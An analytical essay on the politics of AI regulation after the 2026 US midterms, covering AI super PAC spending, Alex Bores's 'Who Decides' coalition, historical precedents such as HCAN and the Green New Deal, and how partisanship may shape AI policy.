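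Totals for the whole election vary, as they did for Bores's primary. Molly White's tracker shows AI super PACs spending $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Their combined total of at least $117 million is higher than White's, probably because it includes spending outside congressional races. Leading the Future, for instance, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida.

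Leading the Future had the higher win rate, with 41 of its 48 congressional candidates winning, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But a group can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, and its support does not necessarily secure their loyalty. Donalds ended up supporting state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails".

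Bores lost to Lasher by about four points, 39.1% to 35%, with 85% of the vote counted. But in November two other Democrats who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help. Rutinel had made his record on AI central to his campaign. Writing an AI law evidently does not prevent a candidate from getting elected to Congress, even if it attracts an $8 million campaign. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, but the national swing could not help Bores because he was running against another Democrat.

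### The advice to keep quiet

In mid-September, just after Who Decides launched, Democratic consultants were privately telling candidates in battleground seats to avoid talking about AI regulation. They feared that tech groups would respond with heavy advertising, according to a Politico report that Common Dreams relayed. Some campaigns were trying to stay within the super PACs' limits without knowing what those limits were.

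They had in mind the 2024 election, when, NOTUS reports, the cryptocurrency industry spent over $130 million through super PACs and helped unseat Sherrod Brown. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future had advised the main crypto super PAC. A candidate in a close race could reasonably decide that a few sentences about AI were not worth the risk of losing as Brown did.

Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, published days after Bores lost, had already reported signs that this threat was fading. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the network was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. Supporters of regulation had outspent it by more than two to one. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the network should have backed Bores, since Lasher wanted a moratorium on data centres and Bores did not.

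The network's donors then began to withdraw their support. Greg Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. By October, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argued after the election that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending.

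Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, thought the other side was making excuses for a defeat. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said. He has a point, because Leading the Future set out to keep Bores out of Congress, and he did not win a seat.

The network's restraint in the autumn also has more than one explanation. Leading the Future says it concentrated on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The threat may also have worked. If candidates in close races were already avoiding the subject of AI regulation on their consultants' advice, the network had less reason to attack them.

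Even so, the consultants' advice looks too cautious in hindsight. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Democrats who campaigned against big technology companies won in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Bores told the reporters that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Brown himself returned to the Senate after running against data centres. But this was a very good year for Democrats, and opposing the industry may not be safe in an average one. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028.

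### Will AI go the way of gun control?

Gioino compares AI with gun laws, where broad support has rarely led Congress to act. In Gallup's polling, 56% to 58% of Americans want stricter gun laws, and Pew has found close to 90% support for background checks in both parties. That is more support than AI regulation has had in any poll, and it is for a more specific measure.

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School, senators voted 54 to 46 in favor of extending background checks to more gun sales, but the proposal needed 60 votes and failed. Congress did not pass a significant gun safety law until 2022, and that law was far narrower.

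The same rule applies to AI. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the midterms that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Trump could also veto a bill. Because a law's supporters have to win at every stage, an industry can stop it by winning at just one. This makes lobbying cheaper for opponents and means even a network with a poor record in elections could get what it wants in Congress.

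But the gun lobby has voters as well as money. Millions of gun owners care about gun laws, and some will vote against a politician over them, while many people who support background checks vote on other issues. The AI industry has no comparable group of voters. Hardly anyone will vote against a senator for requiring safety tests at OpenAI, and thousands of people have already turned out to oppose data centres.

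That makes AI regulation a better prospect than gun control if its supporters come to care about it as much as gun owners care about guns. Most currently don't. A voter who tells a pollster that the government has done too little about AI, but votes based on grocery prices, gives a senator little reason to break with the industry or the president.

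## Can an outside group change what a party runs on?

Most voters won't punish a senator over AI, so Who Decides relies on organised groups to pressure senators. An influential school of political science holds that American parties already respond to this kind of pressure. Two earlier Democratic campaigns, on health care and climate change, give some idea of how much such groups win.

### Parties as coalitions of groups

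Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2012) argue in *A Theory of Political Parties* that parties are coalitions of interest groups and activists, whom they call "policy demanders". These groups bargain over a common agenda, nominate candidates committed to it and work to elect them. The more familiar view is that a party is a team of politicians who choose policies to get elected.

They illustrate this with an imaginary country that has no parties. The shepherds want a tariff on wool, the teachers want new schools, the clergy want to ban alcohol and the coffee growers want a four-lane highway. They decide to cooperate, trim their demands (the coffee growers settle for two lanes) and recruit a candidate who will deliver all four. Some years later, a president whom some of the groups helped elect spends most of the budget on fireworks and neglects the schools and the highway. The groups withdraw their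 support, but he is popular and wins re-election. After that, the groups vet candidates much more carefully.

The fireworks president example shows why groups care so much about nominations. Lobbying someone in office works reliably only if that person already agrees. A group can offer campaign money, but it can't easily tell whether the politician is working for its cause behind the scenes or only casting public votes for it. Before a primary, several people seeking the office compete for endorsements, volunteers and money, and groups can choose among them. Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2011) added in a draft of the same paper that few people pay attention to primaries and that voters can't use party labels to tell the candidates apart, so a small amount of advertising has more effect.

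That is a good argument for briefing and questioning candidates in 2027, as Who Decides plans to do. But Bawn and colleagues were mainly explaining how groups get policies that most voters don't want, such as a tariff that makes clothes more expensive. AI rules are popular, so groups that want them have no reason to hide them. This should make their job easier, although a candidate who can win applause by criticising AI companies also needs a group's help less.

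The theory also describes a different kind of agreement from Bores's "shared floor". Bawn and colleagues give an example in which three legislators each have a bill that benefits their own district by 3 and harms each of the other two by 1. If each legislator votes for their own district's interests, all three bills fail and every district gets 0. If two legislators agree to pass both of their bills and block the third, their districts each get 3 − 1 = 2 and the third district gets −2. None of the three bills would be part of a shared floor, because each harms two of the three districts.

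So a coalition whose members trade support can have a much longer agenda than one limited to what everybody already wants. AI proposals should be easier to trade than these bills, because a teachers' union loses little if a parents' group gets age limits on AI companions. Who Decides could ask its partners to back each other's main demands, but Bores has so far described only the minimum they all agree on.

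### Trump and the limits of the theory

Four of the same political scientists, Marty Cohen, David Karol, Hans Noel and John Zaller, had applied these ideas to presidential races in *The Party Decides* (2008). They argued that politicians, donors and activists largely settle the nomination in an "invisible primary" before anyone votes. According to Pacific Standard's *Will the Party Decide?*, the candidate with the most endorsements from officeholders had tended to win since 1980, and early endorsements predicted the winner far better than fundraising did.

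Then Republicans nominated Donald Trump in 2016, even though he had no major Republican endorsements until well after the first primaries, according to WFDD's *Celebrities, Lies and Outsiders*. McCarty and Schickler (2018), in *On the Theory of Parties*, add that the theory failed to predict Barack Obama's nomination in 2008 and badly underestimated Bernie Sanders in 2016. They note that voters will follow a group's recommendation only if they trust the group, and that the groups may not agree on a candidate. They also think the theory gives too little weight to politicians, who have their own ambitions and resources.

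This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose the nominee, but a smaller one for Who Decides, which wants every serious contender to make the same promises. Even Trump made promises to groups that hadn't chosen him. In May 2016, once he had effectively won the nomination, he published a list of possible Supreme Court justices that conservative legal organisations had helped him draw up. This fits a rival theory that Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* describes, in which ambitious politicians run the party but have to give its groups some of what they want.

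McCarty and Schickler also observe that shared ideology seems to explain the Republican coalition much better than the Democratic one. If so, Bores is probably right to approach Democrats through their separate groups.

### Health Care for America Now

The closest precedent for Who Decides is the coalition Health Care for America Now (HCAN). Large unions, the online campaign group MoveOn and several community networks launched it in July 2008. Every national organisation that joined had to sign a statement of principles, and those on the steering committee also had to commit money and staff.

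Soskis reports in *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act* that HCAN had raised more than $47 million by the time the law passed in March 2010, including $26.5 million from a single foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies. HCAN's own account in The Nation, *What Progressives Did Right to Win Healthcare*, gives $51 million for 2008 to 2010. The $47 million would be worth roughly $70 million today, more than twice what Who Decides hopes to raise.

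HCAN had to cover 43 states, however, and spent about 42% of its money on advertising and other paid media. State organisations got around $15 million, or about $18,000 per state per month ($27,000 in today's money). If Who Decides reaches its target and spends two-thirds of it in its 11 states, it will have about $70,000 per state per month, so by that measure it would be well funded.

In the four months before the 2008 election, HCAN asked members of Congress and candidates to sign its principles. By Election Day, 140 sitting members had signed, including Senators Obama and Joe Biden. Obama signed in October, according to a Politico report quoted in SourceWatch's *Health Care for America Now*. He had secured the nomination in June, so HCAN did not shape his primary promises.

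Other people had done that work a year earlier. The political scientist Jacob Hacker had proposed what became known as the "public option", a government insurance plan that would compete with private ones. Roger Hickey, who co-directed a progressive think-tank, took the idea to "single-payer" activists, who wanted the government to insure everyone, and told them it was the best they could hope for. He then took it to the presidential candidates. John Edwards, Hillary Clinton and Obama all put some version of it in their health plans. In 1992, by contrast, the journalist Mark Schmitt, whom Soskis quotes, says every Democrat had a different plan.

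This is close to what Who Decides wants to achieve by 2028, and it took a specific proposal and a few persistent advocates. But Hickey could also build on earlier work. Health reformers had spent more than a decade thinking about why Bill Clinton's plan failed in 1994, and Massachusetts had passed a law in 2006 that others could copy. AI campaigners have state laws to copy too, but most of the unions and churches that Bores wants as partners have only just started working on AI.

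The Affordable Care Act subsidized private insurance, expanded Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and stopped insurers from turning away people who were already ill. It did not include the public option, which Joseph Lieberman opposed. Democrats needed his vote to overcome Republican obstruction in the Senate. Tom Daschle, a former Senate leader, later wrote that the White House had already given up the public option in July 2009 as part of a deal with hospitals.

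HCAN kept campaigning for the bill when some prominent progressives wanted to kill it. Several people involved told Soskis that losing the public option had even been useful, because conservative Democrats could show they had removed something and progressives got more money for children's health insurance in return. Wendell Primus, Nancy Pelosi's health adviser, thought the fight had distracted from more important matters, such as the size of the subsidies.

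The power to block a dangerous AI model could end up in the same position. It may be the demand that keeps supporters of a pause in the coalition, and also the first thing a hesitant senator asks to remove. Unlike the public option, though, it is central to the law's purpose, and an AI law without it might be little more than the disclosure rules New York already has.

It is hard to say how much credit HCAN deserves, even after two long studies. Cramer and Novick interviewed nearly 70 people for the one Atlantic commissioned, according to their *Executive Summary of Findings and Lessons from the HCAN Campaign*. Soskis interviewed 36 for the other. Most people he quotes thought outside campaigning had been necessary, but few could identify a decision that HCAN alone had changed. HCAN's supporters made more than 873,000 calls to Congress, but opponents were calling too.

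The best evidence comes from Pennsylvania, where HCAN pressured six moderate House Democrats. Four of them voted for the final bill, which passed 219 to 212 and would have failed if four supporters had switched sides. One of those four members and another's district director told HCAN's state director, Marc Stier, that its work had made a difference. Stier acknowledged that they had reasons to flatter an ally, and both members might have voted for the bill anyway. In Colorado, a congresswoman's former spokesman said HCAN had played very little part in her decision.

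Stier's own evidence on the public option supports Bawn and colleagues. HCAN organised calls, protests and newspaper editorials to win over Senator Arlen Specter, but Stier suggests that a challenger to Specter's left in the next Democratic primary influenced him most.

HCAN's evaluators also found that it generally did less well in states without strong progressive organisations, so Who Decides may struggle where its partners are weak. According to Stier, HCAN paid state groups for things it could count, such as event attendance and press coverage, which tempted them to neglect slower work and exaggerate their results. Who Decides could repeat this mistake if it rewarded its partners for the number of questionnaires they collected.

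### The Green New Deal

The Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, started with far less money and much larger demands. On 13 November 2018, a week after Democrats won the House, its members occupied Pelosi's office to call for a Green New Deal, a programme of huge public investment to cut emissions and create jobs. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won her seat, joined them. In February 2019 she and Senator Ed Markey introduced it as a non-binding resolution.

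Six senators running for president, including Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Kamala Harris, co-sponsored the resolution. Most of the candidates, including Biden, also signed a pledge, promoted by Sunrise, to refuse money from the fossil fuel industry. Co-sponsoring the resolution committed the senators to little. When Republicans forced a vote on it that March, all six voted "present", and Democrats dismissed the vote as a stunt.

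Sunrise then endorsed Sanders, whose own Green New Deal would have cost $16.3 trillion. He dropped out in April 2020, and Biden, who won the nomination, disavowed the Green New Deal by name, as described in The Call's critical history of the campaign, *How the Green New Deal Became the Inflation Reduction Act* (2022).

But Biden needed Sanders's supporters, so the two men set up joint policy task forces, and Ocasio-Cortez co-chaired the one on climate. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Climate, jobs, and growth* (2023), Biden's $2 trillion climate plan adopted many ideas from the original Green New Deal, including a carbon-free energy sector by 2035. The movement changed what the nominee ran on even though its own candidate lost the primary. Who Decides might find this hard to repeat. Sunrise had influence in 2020 because its candidate had millions of voters whom Biden wanted,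 and a coalition that stays neutral among the candidates would have no such bloc to offer.

When Biden published his infrastructure plan in March 2021, Sunrise's director, Varshini Prakash, said in a statement that it "would not have been possible without us" (Common Dreams, 2021). She also said that much more was needed. The Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, fell well short of what she wanted. It included an estimated $369 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits for companies and consumers.

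Huber, in *The Inflation Reduction Act Is a Shadow of the Green New Deal*, describes this as a collapse from $6 trillion to $3.5 trillion to $369 billion. The comparison is unfair because the two larger figures also covered childcare, housing and much else. The climate part shrank by around a third, from about $555 billion in the bill that the House passed in November 2021 to $369 billion.

The social programmes that made the Green New Deal distinctive did much worse. Members of the Green New Deal Network, quoted by Common Dreams (2022), said Congress left out housing, childcare, public transport, the removal of lead pipes and a Civilian Climate Corps. Biden later used his executive powers to create a climate corps, but it did not outlast his presidency. In July 2025 Trump signed a law that ended or cut back many of the tax credits too.

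The law's effect on emissions is also smaller than it first appears. *Five Years in a Green New Deal World* (2024), from Senator Markey's office, projects a cut of about 40% by 2030. Huber notes that models predicted cuts of 24% to 35% without the law, which leaves 5 to 16 percentage points attributable to it, before accounting for Trump's repeal.

Supporters and critics of the Inflation Reduction Act both give the climate movement credit for it. Aronoff, in *The IRA Is Not a Green New Deal*, argues that the law would not have happened without the movement but mainly gives tax credits to corporations. Goodrich (2022), in *We Can Thank Green New Dealers for the Inflation Reduction Act*, credits the movement with making clean energy something Democrats had to pass. Sierra's *A People's History of the Inflation Reduction Act* begins with a 2006 climate march through Vermont. Sunrise probably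 made climate change a higher priority for the party, but it had much less control over the contents of the law, which depended on Joe Manchin, a coal-state senator whose vote Democrats needed.

Both campaigns got most presidential candidates to agree, and then one reluctant senator decided how much of the agenda became law. This suggests that Who Decides should care at least as much about Senate candidates as about presidential ones. Most Senate candidates have not signed anything on AI yet, and the least enthusiastic of them could decide what passes in 2029.

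### Bores as a coalition builder

Bores has built coalitions before, though not on this scale. 55 organisations supported the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed. It's hard to know how much difference they made, because Democrats controlled both chambers and 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill in a June 2025 poll that The New Republic cites.

As with the public option, the coalition got its proposal onto the agenda but could not control the final negotiation, which was with Governor Hochul.

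Democratic state lawmakers have cooperated in more detail through "Frontier AI Legislators", a group chat Bores founded. He told Axios that lobbyists had been going from state to state and sometimes telling people different things. Members of the chat could compare what they had heard. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, said the chat made her less afraid to work on heavily lobbied bills, because often only one or two people in a state legislature lead on AI.

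The chat also affected the RAISE Act. Negotiations had weakened the bill's section on outside audits, and some members of the chat worried that lawmakers elsewhere would treat the weak version as the most they could ask for. Partly for that reason, Bores and his co-sponsor removed the section and saved the issue for another bill. Similarly, if a common agenda for 2028 sets its minimum demands too low, candidates may treat them as the most they need to support. Bores has shown that he sometimes prefers no clause to a weak one, but his partners may disagree after spending a year negotiating one.

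Bores also has some standing with the unions he needs, which helped found HCAN and supplied much of its strength. During his campaign he had the endorsement of New York's AFL-CIO, the state federation of unions, and said ten unions backed him, according to CBS News' *Alex Bores discusses his candidacy for Rep. Jerry Nadler's seat*. But New York is not among the 11 states Who Decides has chosen, and a New York union's endorsement may not matter much to its counterpart in Nevada.

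### Who has been in touch

By Bores's count, seven presidential contenders and 16 members of Congress had contacted him by mid-September. All were Democrats. He told Gioino he would talk to people from any party.

Independent reporting supports the part about Congress in general terms. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes an account by Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, in Intelligencer, New York magazine's news and politics section. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That September he had planned to meet one representative, but about six members came through the room with questions such as "How much time do we have?" The Associated Press also found presidential hopefuls eager to talk about AI. These accounts don't confirm Bores's figures, and they suggest that politicians were seeking out anyone who knew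 the subject.

The sixteen members had also only asked to talk and had made no commitment, and they were about 6% of the Democrats then in Congress. Within four months of its launch, HCAN had signatures from a number of people equal to about half of the Democrats in Congress. A fairer comparison will be possible once Who Decides has a statement for candidates to sign.

### Other groups advising the same candidates

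The people Bores wants to persuade will hear from many others. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has sent his memo to potential candidates, and Guardrails Action has threatened to oppose those who refuse to commit to regulation. Three efforts overlap more directly with Who Decides.

Tomorrow Together is mainly working on how Democrats should talk to voters about AI. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder, told ABC News that voters didn't know which party to trust on the issue at the start of the election cycle, and that Democrats now had the lead. His colleague Maddie Kriger said the group also wanted to be ready for "more and worse AI incidents" in the next year. A candidate could use the group's research to learn which promise is popular, but Who Decides plans to get the promise in writing and have membership organisations remember it.

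The American Innovation Policy Forum has more expertise in government. Its founder, Alex Roark, worked at the federal communications regulator under Biden, and other former officials sit on its advisory council. According to Axios, the forum planned to turn what it heard at public meetings into recommendations, which its fellows would start presenting to lawmakers in autumn 2026. It could probably write a better bill than a coalition of unions and churches. But it has nothing to offer or withhold, such as an endorsement or volunteers, when a candidate ignores its advice. The two groups would complement each other well if the forum worked out the details of proposals that Bores's partners had agreed to support.

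Brad Carson's possible run for president is harder to fit in. Carson represented a district in Oklahoma for two terms, lost a Senate race in 2004, and later served as undersecretary of the Army and president of the University of Tulsa. While at the university, he co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, and in 2025 he left to lead it full time, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). He thinks today's harms are connected to the danger of losing control of AI, because technology that weakens democracy and clear thinking will leave people less able to deal with the larger threat. That argument could help Who Decides get a parents' group and a donor worried about catastrophe to support the same agenda.

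A person familiar with Carson's plans told McHugh that a campaign would be a "keyhole shot" and that Carson had not made a final decision. He could lose badly and still have an effect, because a candidate, unlike a nonprofit, can raise a subject in every debate and force rivals to respond. Jay Inslee, then governor of Washington, ran for the 2020 nomination almost entirely on climate change, polled at around 1% and dropped out in August 2019. Two weeks later, Warren adopted much of his climate plan.

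But if Carson ran, other candidates might see AI safety as his issue and credit him with anything they adopted. He would also need endorsements from some of the groups that Who Decides wants to keep together. His political network spent millions of dollars supporting Republicans in 2026, which could especially annoy Democratic activists. Who Decides could offer every other contender a way to support AI rules without appearing to follow Carson, as long as it stayed clearly separate from his campaign and its donors.

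Many groups can still agree. In health care, several organisations and experts spent years promoting similar ideas, so by 2007 a candidate heard much the same advice from all of them. HCAN then gave those groups one set of principles to defend. The AI groups are still working out their positions as they form, and a candidate who dislikes one group's questions can look for easier ones from another. The number of groups probably makes agreement harder, at least for 2027. Bores could make agreement more likely by getting the other groups to adopt two or three identical questions, including whether the government should be able to block a model, before any of them endorses candidates.

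## Should AI safety be one party's cause?

Who Decides works only with Democratic candidates. Bores has said he would talk to Republicans too, but none had contacted him by the launch. During the primary, he wrote in The Nation that a successful campaign like his could help to "unite the Democratic Party against a common enemy". But within days of launching Who Decides, he told the Associated Press, in a story published by Boston 25 News, that "both sides of the aisle" seemed to be talking about the need to act.

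Until Donald Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, Democrats need either his agreement or a lot of Republican votes to pass any federal law on AI. Making AI safety a Democratic cause could help the party in 2028 but make it harder to pass a law before then.

### Trump's position

On 14 September 2026, the day before the launch, Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he also argued that limits on AI would help China overtake the United States, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

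Vice-President JD Vance told reporters that companies begging for rules felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*. Critics of Anthropic on the left have a similar suspicion.

Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, as saying Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". That milder claim is easier to defend, because Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of such a disaster at more than 10%, could still think that people will probably survive. On Johnson's reading, the dispute is about whether a risk of that size justifies binding rules.

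Trump's government has also done more than his posts suggest. On 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" posts, he and six technology executives signed a one-page accord on what he now calls "super intelligence". Companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, have their own teams check them, bring in independent auditors and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* notes that the text allows for its measures to become law later.

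So Trump already accepts outside audits in some form. Democrats would mainly add legal force and the power to stop a model, which are the parts he is most likely to resist.

### Why Democrats might want the issue to themselves

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among them in early December on which ideas should go into a final AI bill. Lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate needed a new committee to handle AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

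A divided party can't negotiate well. If the White House offered to make the September accord law in exchange for overriding state laws, some Democrats would want to accept and others would refuse. Agreeing on minimum terms first would help them answer, even if the eventual law had Republican sponsors.

The electoral argument for making AI safety a Democratic cause is that it would set the party apart from Republicans. Karthik Ganapathy, a co-founder of the Democratic group Tomorrow Together, told ABC News that on AI "I'd rather be us than them", meaning the Republicans. Candidates who support regulation risk an expensive attack campaign, so they need an electoral advantage in return, and an opponent tied to an unpopular president gives them one. If both parties promised the same safety tests, voters who cared about AI would have less reason to choose between them.

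But this gives Democrats an incentive to keep the disagreement going. A candidate planning to run against Trump's refusal to regulate AI would lose a good campaign argument if Trump signed a strong bill in 2027. Party strategists and people who want a law as soon as possible may therefore want different things from the same campaign.

Democrats can do more on their own in the states, where Trump has no veto. In November they gained full control of six more state governments and raised their number of governors to 30, Lau and colleagues report. New York passed the RAISE Act under Democratic control, and other states they control could pass similar laws without Republican votes. A federal law or a successful court challenge could still override these state laws, but Democrats in Congress are now well placed to block such a federal law.

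### How many Republicans a federal law would need

Democrats have won 260 House seats, and two Louisiana races go to runoffs on 12 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). They will have 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

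| Route to a law | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Trump agrees to it | 218 votes, so no Republicans | 60 votes to end a filibuster, so 4 Republicans |
| Congress overrides his veto | 290 votes, so 30 Republicans | 67 votes, so 11 Republicans |

If Democrats won both runoffs, an override would take 28 House Republicans, or about one in six, and about one in four Republican senators. That's a lot, but Democrats would have needed far more before the midterms.

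Every Democrat who voted no would raise the number of Republicans needed by one. If 20 House Democrats thought a licensing system went too far, the party would need about 50 Republicans to override a veto. Persuading those Democrats would help a bipartisan bill as much as persuading 20 Republicans, and it is much closer to what Who Decides plans to do.

Congress rarely overrides a veto. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode only one of those vetoes, on the annual defence bill in January 2021. He had objected partly because the bill did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. The House voted to override by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, because members of both parties wanted the defence bill to pass, whatever they thought about internet companies.

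That suggests Democrats could get AI rules past him by attaching a narrow measure, such as a requirement to report stolen model weights, to a defence bill that Republicans were unwilling to lose. Members of both parties are already trying to tighten controls on chip exports through this year's bill. A licensing system would be much harder to attach because it is large and has little to do with military spending.

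Trump might also be willing to sign something. Before the midterms he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but on 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). On 3 December he signed a law that speeds up permits for energy projects and requires new data centres to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* quotes him saying that "bipartisan" was perhaps the most important word in describing the law.

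The data-centre provision is close to what Bores proposed in February, and Who Decides' partners could easily have included it in their shared floor. Democrats got it by working with Republicans, but in return they accepted limits on who can sue over a project and a shorter time for environmental challenges, so some communities may find it harder to stop a data centre. Republicans also still controlled the Congress that passed the law. Trump may be less willing to sign bills when Democrats are choosing them.

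### What a party label does to opinion

When politicians argue about an unfamiliar issue, many voters base their opinion on their party's position. Geoffrey Cohen tested this in *Party over Policy* (2003). He gave liberal and conservative students a report about either a generous or a harsh welfare plan. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one. When the report said which party's legislators supported the plan, students tended to follow their own party, even when that meant liberals backing the harsh plan and conservatives the generous one. Most of them thought they had judged the plan on its details.

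The students were judging an invented plan with little else to go on, so the effect in a real campaign is probably smaller. But voters have less to go on with AI policy than with most issues. Bores thinks he has an opportunity because voters have no "answer key" for AI. If he's right, a Democratic label could quickly win over Democrats and put off Republicans.

American voters moved apart on climate change in roughly this way. In the late 1990s similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with around four in ten Republicans. *Party Cues in the News* (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, analysed more than 8,000 news stories and found that Democratic politicians appeared more often than Republicans and took a more consistent position. The study linked growing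 scepticism among Republican voters to those Democratic messages, which suggests a backlash.

This is the best evidence against a partisan campaign, because the Democrats were broadly right about climate science and still seem to have pushed some Republicans away. It is not conclusive, because fossil-fuel companies and conservative think-tanks were attacking climate science in the same years, and a study of trends in news coverage can't fully separate their influence from the Democrats'.

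AI also differs from climate change because the loudest voice has been Trump's. He has told Republicans very clearly that the warnings are false, so they don't have to infer their party's position from what Democrats say. Who Decides might therefore add little to their sense of where the party stands. Even so, most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area in November, after a year of hearing Trump praise data centres. People seem less willing to follow a leader on something they can see from their house, so they may be more willing to follow him on model evaluations, which hardly anyone sees.

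### Are voters already dividing?

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned. By June 2025, the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

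Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in 2023. Boston 25 News reports that Democrats were now the more worried party. The overall share held steady because Democrats became more concerned while Republicans became less so.

Another poll, in May 2026, had a similar result, with 44% of Republicans saying their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, according to The Washington Times (2026).

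All of this predates Trump's "hoax" posts and Who Decides. Bores can reasonably argue that he did not start the division and that staying neutral might not stop it. Someone worried about polarisation could reply that the gap is still small enough that it is worth trying not to widen it.

Some of the difference is about who is in office. In February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes Democrats becoming more sceptical than Republicans as "a shift". The most likely explanation is that Democrats trusted Joe Biden's government more than they trust Trump's. If a Democrat won in 2028, the two parties could easily change places again.

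Republican voters may be growing more relaxed about everyday AI such as chatbots while still wanting regulation and someone to check the most powerful models. In the Fox News poll in May, 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public over promoting innovation.

### Republicans who want limits

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former sales manager at Google, wrote a bill much like the RAISE Act, with nearly identical thresholds for computing power and revenue. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, if they ran large chatbots that children could use, publish a child protection plan. Unlike the RAISE Act, it would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

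The bill passed a House committee without opposition, but it died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

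One state primary shows that opposing the White House on AI need not end a Republican's career. It can't show that Republican voters reward AI regulation, since Fiefia had other strengths and campaigned on other issues. It also suggests that Republican legislators are more vulnerable to pressure from Trump than Republican voters are, which would make an override harder because legislators would have to cast the votes.

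Fiefia leads a national task force on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat in Bores's group chat. He also signed a letter from 203 state lawmakers opposing a federal freeze on state AI laws. So at least one member of the all-Democratic chat also works across party lines, and she apparently finds both approaches useful.

National Republicans have been more cautious, with exceptions. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wrote on the day of Trump's "hoax" posts that "we must slow down development of AI" so that government could catch up. His opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to halt frontier research altogether, so both candidates in a close race wanted at least a slowdown. Rogers lost, and Democrats kept every Senate seat they already held.

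Florida governor Ron DeSantis has distanced himself from Trump's support for the AI industry, and in December 2025 he proposed an AI bill of rights for his state. Many people expect him to run for president again. If he made AI an issue in the 2028 Republican primaries, his rivals would have to take positions too, but Who Decides has no plan to send them its questionnaire.

Part of the Republican coalition would probably welcome an effort to regulate AI. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel in 2025 that Trump should listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement, who had "deep concerns about the future of AI". Bores hopes to reach some of the same kinds of people through churches and parents' groups. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, planned a joint event with Bernie Sanders in September to call for "pro-human" AI.

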